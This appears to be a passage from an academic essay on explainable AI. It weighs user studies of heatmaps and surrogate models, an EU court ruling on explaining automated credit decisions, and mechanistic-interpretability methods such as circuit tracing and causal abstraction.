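If the approximation view is right about what makes an explanation useful, people should predict a model better when its explanations are more accurate. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree. Each participant saw a series of jagged lines and predicted whether an AI would put each one in class A or class B. Every line contained either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B), 30 points wide, hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A heatmap showed participants where on the line to look, but not whether they were looking at a peak or a valley.

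The researchers assigned the class of each line themselves instead of using a real AI, so they knew which region a correct heatmap should highlight. They gave a quarter of the participants correct heatmaps. For the rest, they shifted the highlighted region sideways so that it overlapped the true region by 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without it. Guessing would get half of them right. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants what pattern they thought the AI used.

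| Overlap with the true region | Average share of correct predictions | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

On average, people who used heatmaps with 70% overlap did little better than chance, even though these heatmaps still covered about 21 of the 30 points that matter. Reducing the overlap to 55% made no meaningful difference, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. With correct heatmaps, some participants predicted very well while others stayed near chance, but nobody got more than 75% right with 70% or 55% overlap.

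These results give the approximation view mixed support. Accuracy mattered, but a moderately accurate explanation barely helped, and a perfect one was not enough for many people. "Correctness" here means overlap with the right region, whereas fidelity means agreement between two models' outputs, so the percentages do not translate directly into fidelity scores. The lines were also meaningless by design, whereas a radiologist can bring medical knowledge to a heatmap. Baer and colleagues chose meaningless lines because, in earlier experiments with pictures, people could often work out the answer just by looking, which made it hard to tell whether the explanation had helped.

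The experiment also raises a problem for Páez. Some participants predicted the AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern. Páez says there is no single benchmark for understanding, so his account doesn't settle whether these people understood the AI. An auditor might be satisfied with their predictions, but someone who used their descriptions to explain a refusal to an applicant would pass on a false reason.

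### Rules, weights and counterfactuals

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested surrogates of the kind Páez recommends. The researchers trained one small neural network to rate wine and another to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous, using six attributes for each. They then fitted two surrogates to each network, a linear model shown as a list of weights and a decision tree shown as rules. Over 27,600 trials, 340 people used the weights, the rules or both to predict a network's answer, or to change one attribute so that the answer would reverse.

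Weights helped most with wine, where the attributes had roughly linear effects, and rules helped most with mushrooms, where the effects were not linear. People could apply the rules while looking at them but had more trouble remembering them. They were also worse at working out what would reverse an answer than at predicting one. This result suggests that what-if reasoning is hard even with a tree in view, although Páez expects trees to make it easy because people can follow the other branches.

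Some of the difficulty probably came from the surrogates. Bin Rawshan and colleagues also built a computer simulation of how their participants reasoned. It reversed more answers when it went well past the surrogate's thresholds, which suggests that these thresholds were often in the wrong place. A surrogate that is good enough to predict most decisions can still be a poor guide to changing one. For example, a surrogate for the loan program might use the rule "approve if income is at least 35". That rule could be right about most applicants, but if our applicant, who owes 10, raised their income to 35, they would get 35 − 20 = 15 and be refused again.

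The evidence on local explanations is older, and much of it is discouraging. Páez cites a 2020 study by Ahmed Alqaraawi and colleagues, who showed people heatmaps of the parts of images a network had relied on. The heatmaps gave them "very limited help" in predicting the network's output for new images. In a 2021 experiment by Jasper van der Waa and colleagues, people received a system's advice with rules, counterfactuals or no explanation. Rules helped them identify the decisive factor but not predict the system's advice in new situations, and counterfactuals helped with neither.

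Páez uses both studies against local explanations, and they are relevant as evidence about prediction. But van der Waa's result also counts against rules by Páez's own standard, because predicting the advice in a new situation is the kind of what-if inference that is supposed to show understanding.

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a more recent study of loan decisions, found that participants understood counterfactuals less well than lists of important features. None of these results shows that counterfactuals fail at what they do best. To test that, researchers would have to give them to people who had been refused and see whether more of those people later got what they wanted.

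### Feeling that one understands

Many studies only ask people whether they feel they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised people's ratings of their understanding and trust. Trust ratings rose by 0.255 points, and 0.239 of that was associated with the increase in perceived understanding. According to the paper, this pattern doesn't prove that either increase caused the other. Neither rating measures whether anyone could predict, change or contest a decision.

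Baer and colleagues' experiment gives a reason not to use such ratings as a substitute. Participants' ratings were correlated with how well they predicted the decisions, but only when the heatmaps were fully correct. People with faulty explanations, who most needed to notice the problem, could not rely on their own sense of understanding. This supports Mittelstadt and colleagues' worry that an explanation can persuade people without informing them.

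A better test measures what people can do before and after they see an explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) does this with language models. People predict how a model will answer a follow-up question, first without the model's explanation of its earlier answer and then with it. The difference between the two scores measures how much the explanation improved their predictions beyond what they could have guessed without it.

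*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey of user studies that found inconsistent results for trust, usability, understanding and the joint performance of people and AI. It also describes research in which explaining individual predictions did not significantly improve people's performance compared with showing them only the AI's confidence. Some inconsistency is to be expected because the studies measure different things. Many explanation methods have never been tested with users. Mark Keane and colleagues, whom Páez cites, surveyed papers on counterfactual explanations and found that most included no user study.

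### What a court required of an explanation

Courts have had to decide what counts as an adequate explanation without waiting for this research. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a woman, known as CK, to whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. CK asked for this information, and an Austrian court had to work out what she should get.

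Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally, and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. Yet its actual assessment had rated her as unable to afford €10 a month. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that led to the same value. The expert also wanted her to receive a list of scores calculated with the same formula over a year, so that she could check all this.

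The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that people are entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. A company cannot avoid this duty by saying that its system is too complicated to explain.

A bank would therefore not meet its obligation by sending an applicant its network's full list of weights and every step of the calculation. This doesn't refute Erasmus and colleagues, who say that such a list explains the output but don't claim that an applicant could understand it. The Court objected to the form of the information and did not say that a full description would be false or irrelevant. Its requirements resemble the two parts of the interpretation view, a true account of what happened and a version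 that the person can follow.

The word "actually" makes the ruling harder to reconcile with the idea that an explanation need not be true. Dun & Bradstreet's statement about equal weighting was easy to understand, but the Court still required the company to explain how it had reached the real result if that result differed from the statement. The ruling doesn't settle how much error an explanation may contain. A surrogate with narrow, stated limits might describe the principles that a bank applied. The rule about people from the north would not describe them, no matter how many decisions it predicted, because the program never used their addresses.

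The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different data would have led to a different result. Such a counterfactual explanation may not serve what the Court called the main purpose of the right, which is to let people express their views on a decision and contest it. In the loan example, a counterfactual about income would not prompt an applicant to question the debt on file. The ruling partly guards against this by requiring that people also be able to tell which of their data the company used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), goes slightly further and says that people must be able to understand how the company used that data. A separate part of the same law lets people check the data themselves.

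Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company that claims this must give the information to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much of it the person may see. A regulator with access to the model could change the applicant's debt from 10 to 5, run the model again and see the refusal turn into an approval. The applicant cannot do this because they have only the letter from the bank.

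## Explanations built from a network's internal parts

A regulator with access to the bank's model can change an applicant's debt and run the program again. They can also overwrite a number halfway through the calculation and see whether the decision changes. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* use experiments like this to find which parts and operations inside a network produce its behaviour. If they can find the real mechanism, there may be no need to choose between approximating a network and interpreting it.

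### The case for looking inside

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that most research on explainable AI follows a "divide-and-conquer" strategy. Researchers choose a method, such as LIME, for each user and question, but the answers never combine into an account of how the network works as a whole.

One example is CLIP, a network that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A heatmap could show that the label mattered, but not why it outweighed the apple. The researchers found neurons inside CLIP that respond to both images and text. This finding explains the mistake and predicts that other labels will cause similar ones.

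Kästner and Crook recommend studying networks as biologists study organisms. Their example is work by Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah's team generated images that strongly activated each neuron in the early layers, sorted the neurons into families, and traced the connections backwards from those that seemed to respond to curves. They found that early neurons detect simple edges and that later ones combine these into lines and then curves. This process involves more than 50,000 weights but can be described in a few sentences.

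The researchers showed that the neurons were not just detecting particular curved objects, since artificial curves activated them whatever the curves' colour or filling. One researcher then built a curve detector by hand-setting the weights to follow the proposed algorithm, and it responded to images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, since a wrong account would probably have failed it.

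The curve detector fits the interpretation view well. The 50,000 weights are the difficult explanation, the few sentences are the understandable one, and the traced connections show how the two are related. The explanation is still partly an approximation, because the hand-built detector responded similarly but not identically to the original.

One successful case doesn't show that whole networks have such tidy parts, and Stein doubts that they do. Kästner and Crook reply that systems can be more or less decomposable, that the relevant parts need not be single neurons or layers, and that researchers can only find out how far a given network can be decomposed by trying. They admit that the work is slow and expensive, and that it may be worth doing only where mistakes do serious harm.

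Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by four requirements. Its explanations must be about the network itself, not the product built around it, such as a chatbot with a search tool. They must also refer to things that really exist, follow a chain of causes without gaps, and be falsifiable, meaning an experiment could show them wrong.

They also distinguish *behavioural faithfulness*, a match in outputs, from *explanatory faithfulness*, a match in steps. "Take the larger of x and −x" is only behaviourally faithful to the small network. To be explanatorily faithful, an explanation must predict intermediate values that "closely match" the network's at each layer.

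This standard is much stricter than fidelity because it applies to every layer instead of only the last, but a close match is still an approximation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that how precise an explanation should be depends on its purpose, so even an account of the real mechanism needs a stated tolerance for error.

### Circuit tracing, step by step

Circuit tracing, a method from the AI company Anthropic, involves both approximation and interpretation. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed it for language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) of a text. Besides attention, most layers of such a model contain a block of neurons that processes the information at each token.

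Single neurons make poor building blocks for an explanation because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a substitute for the blocks of neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder. It contains up to 30 million *features*, artificial units of which only about a hundred are active at any token. Training minimises

Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + a penalty for active features,

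where y is the output of a block of neurons, ŷ is the transcoder's imitation of it, and the sum runs over the layers. LIME's formula has the same two ingredients, mismatch and complexity. But LIME imitates a model's final outputs, whereas the transcoder imitates signals inside the model.

Replacing the neurons with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. For an 18-layer language model, the replacement model built with the largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with at least 80% confidence, so the two models would presumably agree more often on ordinary text.

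That is still a large gap, so they build a *local replacement model* for each prompt they study. This model keeps the attention pattern fixed and adds back whatever the transcoder missed on that prompt as error terms, so its outputs match the original model's exactly.

The exact match is no evidence that the replacement is right, because an error term can make any replacement match. Suppose a replacement for the small network computes 0.9 × |x|. At −3 it gives 2.7, and an error term of 0.3 brings the output to 3. But a useless replacement that always gives 0 would also reach 3, with an error term of 3. An error term calculated for one input also may not correct the output for another. At −4, the better replacement with the same error term gives 3.6 + 0.3 = 3.9, while the network gives 4. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the local replacement model may not use the same mechanisms as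 the original.

They next calculate how strongly each active feature affects the others on the chosen prompt. The strength of a connection is the activity of the feature it starts from, multiplied by the weight between the two features. The resulting *attribution graph* can have millions of connections, so a program removes the least influential parts. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the amount of behaviour explained by 20%.

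People then inspect the features, group similar ones and name them. In one example, the model received "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and continued with "DAG". In the labelled graph, the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features that promote that word's first letter, and these activate features labelled "say DAG". "National" has little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly changes the attention pattern, which their method does not explain.

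| Step | Approximation or interpretation |
|---|---|
| Train the transcoder to imitate the neurons | Approximation |
| Add error terms and fix the attention pattern | Exact for one prompt, an approximation for any other |
| Calculate the connections | Exact for the local replacement model |
| Remove the least influential parts | Approximation |
| Group and name the features | Interpretation, in the sense of giving meaning |

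Ameisen and colleagues tested a graph by strengthening or weakening a feature's signal and checking whether other features and the output changed as the graph predicted. The results generally agreed with the graphs, with some deviations. These tests matter more than the exact match, because a useless replacement would fail them.

A name can be wrong even when the graph is right. For example, the curve neurons would have been misnamed if they had turned out to detect particular objects. Researchers who name a feature also assume that people have, or can form, a concept for what the feature responds to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if this assumption is mostly true, but they leave the argument for it to future work.

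In a joint review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that other groups have reproduced many of the findings on other models. In Google's Gemma 2, for instance, the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" activated features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin". The graph also contained shortcuts from Dallas to Austin.

But the review also describes serious limits. Each graph covers one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. Graphs of addition contain features that work like entries in a lookup table, whereas other researchers, using different methods, found evidence that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry. Lindsey and colleagues think the transcoder can break up such shapes because it is trained to preserve information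 but not its geometry. In many graphs, the error terms are also so prominent that nobody can trace the important paths.

On balance, circuit tracing favours the approximation view. Its graphs describe a second model, so they meet Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirement (that explanations refer to real things) only as far as experiments on the original model confirm them. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs, with suitable caution, as partially revealing the steps a model took.

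### Testing an algorithm with interventions

Researchers can also work in the opposite direction, starting with a simple algorithm and testing whether a network carries it out. The theory behind this is called *causal abstraction*. An algorithm abstracts a network if some map translates the network's internal states into the algorithm's variables such that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

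One algorithm for the absolute value of x computes p, the amount by which x is above zero, and n, the amount by which it is below, and outputs p + n. For −3, p is 0 and n is 3. For 5, p is 5 and n is 0. If we run the algorithm on −3 but replace p with the value it has for 5, it outputs 5 + 3 = 8.

In the small network, the natural map takes p from the first hidden unit and n from the second. If we run the network on −3 but set the first hidden unit to 5, the output is also 8. We could not have learned this from an ordinary input, since no number is both above and below zero.

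The alternative thermostat network computes 2 × ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 10) + 10. Its hidden values at −3 are 0 and 7. Setting the first one to 5 gives

2 × 5 − 7 + 10 = 13,

not 8. With the same map, this network fails the test, so the experiment separates two networks that LIME could not tell apart near −3.

A network can also pass the test for only some swaps. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. If we take both inputs from −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, there are 36 ways to swap p. The original network gets all 36 right and the alternative gets 12, or 33%. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) instead measure how far an abstraction's output is from the network's. They call the abstraction η-faithful if the difference never exceeds η on the task. With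 η = 1, this definition allows errors as large as those of the three-branch rule between −4 and 4.

Erasmus and colleagues left vague the process that connects a difficult explanation to a simple one. Causal abstraction defines that process precisely, as the map. In this respect it favours the interpretation view, though the scores also make the connection a matter of degree.

Everything depends on which maps we allow. Call the alternative network's hidden values h₁ and h₂, and take p from h₁ as before but n from the combination h₁ − h₂ + 10. At −3, this gives p = 0 and n = 0 − 7 + 10 = 3, as it should. Changing p to 5 while keeping n at 3 now means setting h₁ to 5 and h₂ to 12, and the output is

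2 × 5 − 12 + 10 = 8.

The alternative network now passes every such test for inputs of −10 or above. This leaves open whether it was carrying out the algorithm all along or whether we read the algorithm into it by choosing a convenient map.

### Maps that do the work themselves

Researchers have good reason to allow combinations, because networks often spread a concept over many neurons. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), most work on causal abstraction assumes linear maps, although the definition does not require them. The original search method used only rotations and similar maps, none of which would work for the alternative network. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens without such restrictions.

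They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, every algorithm for a task then abstracts every network that solves it. The main assumption is that no two inputs produce the same hidden values in any layer. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore recover the input from the hidden values, calculate whatever the algorithm needs and store the answer in the place that the test checks. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that every output can be reached from some hidden values in each layer, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

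Sutter and colleagues trained some of these maps, because a proof that they exist does not show that anyone could find one. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". Their algorithm had a single intermediate variable for the order of the names. They tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters.

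With a complicated map, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of every size, even though their weights were random and they could not do the task. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly throughout training. The scores of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's ability.

Sutter and colleagues also tested a map on sentences with names that were not in its training data, and the score dropped sharply. The map had apparently memorised facts about particular names. This suggests that testing every map on new kinds of input would be a practical safeguard. Researchers would still have to decide how complicated a map to allow, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do so. They recommend linear maps where there is reason to think that the network stores the relevant information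 linearly.

These results count against judging explanations by closeness alone, since an explanation can score perfectly on an untrained network without explaining anything about it. They support the interpretation view's requirement that a process connect the two explanations, but they also show that people need to understand that process as well as the new explanation. If the process is an eight-layer network that nobody can follow, a user has no more reason to trust the simple explanation than an applicant has to trust a bare list of reasons.

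### Many explanations that pass

Even with simple maps, several explanations can pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which gives 1 only if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps. One can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or check separately for "only the first" and "only the second". The network was small enough for them to search it exhaustively for explanations.

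They first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to assign a logical step to every neuron that fit the neuron's activity. There were 535.8 ways per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in total.

They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched the network for groups of neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm, so neither the algorithm nor its location in the network was unique.

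Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, though the decline stopped being significant after four functions. Large models have to do many things, so they may also have fewer explanations. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

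Some of this variety comes from a lenient test. Suppose a network approves a loan if two identical units add up to more than zero. Either unit would give the same decisions by itself, so each unit alone passes as a circuit, as do both together, even though the network adds both. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal justification for whatever an explanation leaves out, and a test that checked the sum as well as the decision would reject the two smaller circuits. Redundancy is a less convincing explanation for the 159 mappings, which had to hold up under interventions on the network's internal values.

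The results challenge the claim that a network that generalises has a unique ur-explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this claim by adapting the argument from the philosophy of science that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if those theories were not roughly true. In their version, it would be a strange coincidence if an explanation correctly predicted a network's activity layer by layer and under intervention, and yet was wrong. But if two incompatible algorithms can both match the same network perfectly, a wrong explanation can pass these tests without any strange coincidence. Their argument might still hold for large models and stricter tests, but someone would have to show that the competing explanations disappear in those cases.

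Erasmus and colleagues allow one difficult explanation to have many interpretations, and the XOR network's full calculation stays the same whichever logical steps people assign to its neurons. But if two algorithms are incompatible, the network cannot really be using both. A defender of the interpretation view would have to make a weaker claim, such as that the network's states can be translated into the steps of either algorithm.

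Having several explanations for the same network is less of a problem for the approximation view, since nobody expects a surrogate to be the only one that fits. Méloux and colleagues describe a similar, pragmatic position, in which several explanations are acceptable if they help people predict and control the network. They also doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would help, because it seems odd to reject an entirely different one for having one more neuron.

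### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva respond to this many-to-many relationship by asking whether two models share an interpretation, without first stating what that interpretation is. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

To apply it, they make variants of each model by altering parts that do not affect its behaviour on the task, so that a variant should keep the same interpretation. They then check whether a model's internal activity is more like that of its own variant or that of the other model, judging similarity by how well a linear map converts one set of activity into the other. If the two models share an interpretation, a model's own variant should have no advantage. Over n rounds with two comparisons each, the score is

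congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|,

where s counts the comparisons in which the model's own variant was at least as close. With 100 rounds, s = 100 gives a score of 1, s = 190 gives 0.1 and s = 200 gives 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known answers, checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. The score therefore seems to capture broad similarities in method as well as exact matches.

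They then compared models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Earlier researchers had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families but only 0.13 between them. If such results hold up, researchers could study a model with 160 million parameters and apply what they learn to one with 2.8 billion, at least for this task.

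This work supports the interpretation view, but its definition of interpretation allows for approximation. Sun and Toneva treat an interpretation as a simpler causal account that abstracts a network's circuit, and η limits how far its outputs may deviate. They also allow a circuit to count as an interpretation of itself. Congruity doesn't measure human understanding, so two models could score 1 even if nobody understands what either is doing.

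The method also depends on earlier findings more than its aim suggests. Sun and Toneva made variants of the language models by altering parts that previous studies had placed outside the relevant circuit, but Méloux and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that there is only one such circuit. The result of a comparison also depends on which maps it allows. For inputs of −10 or higher, a linear map with a constant added converts the hidden values of either thermostat network exactly into those of the other. A comparison that allows such maps would find no difference between the networks, but one that matches hidden units individually would find a difference.
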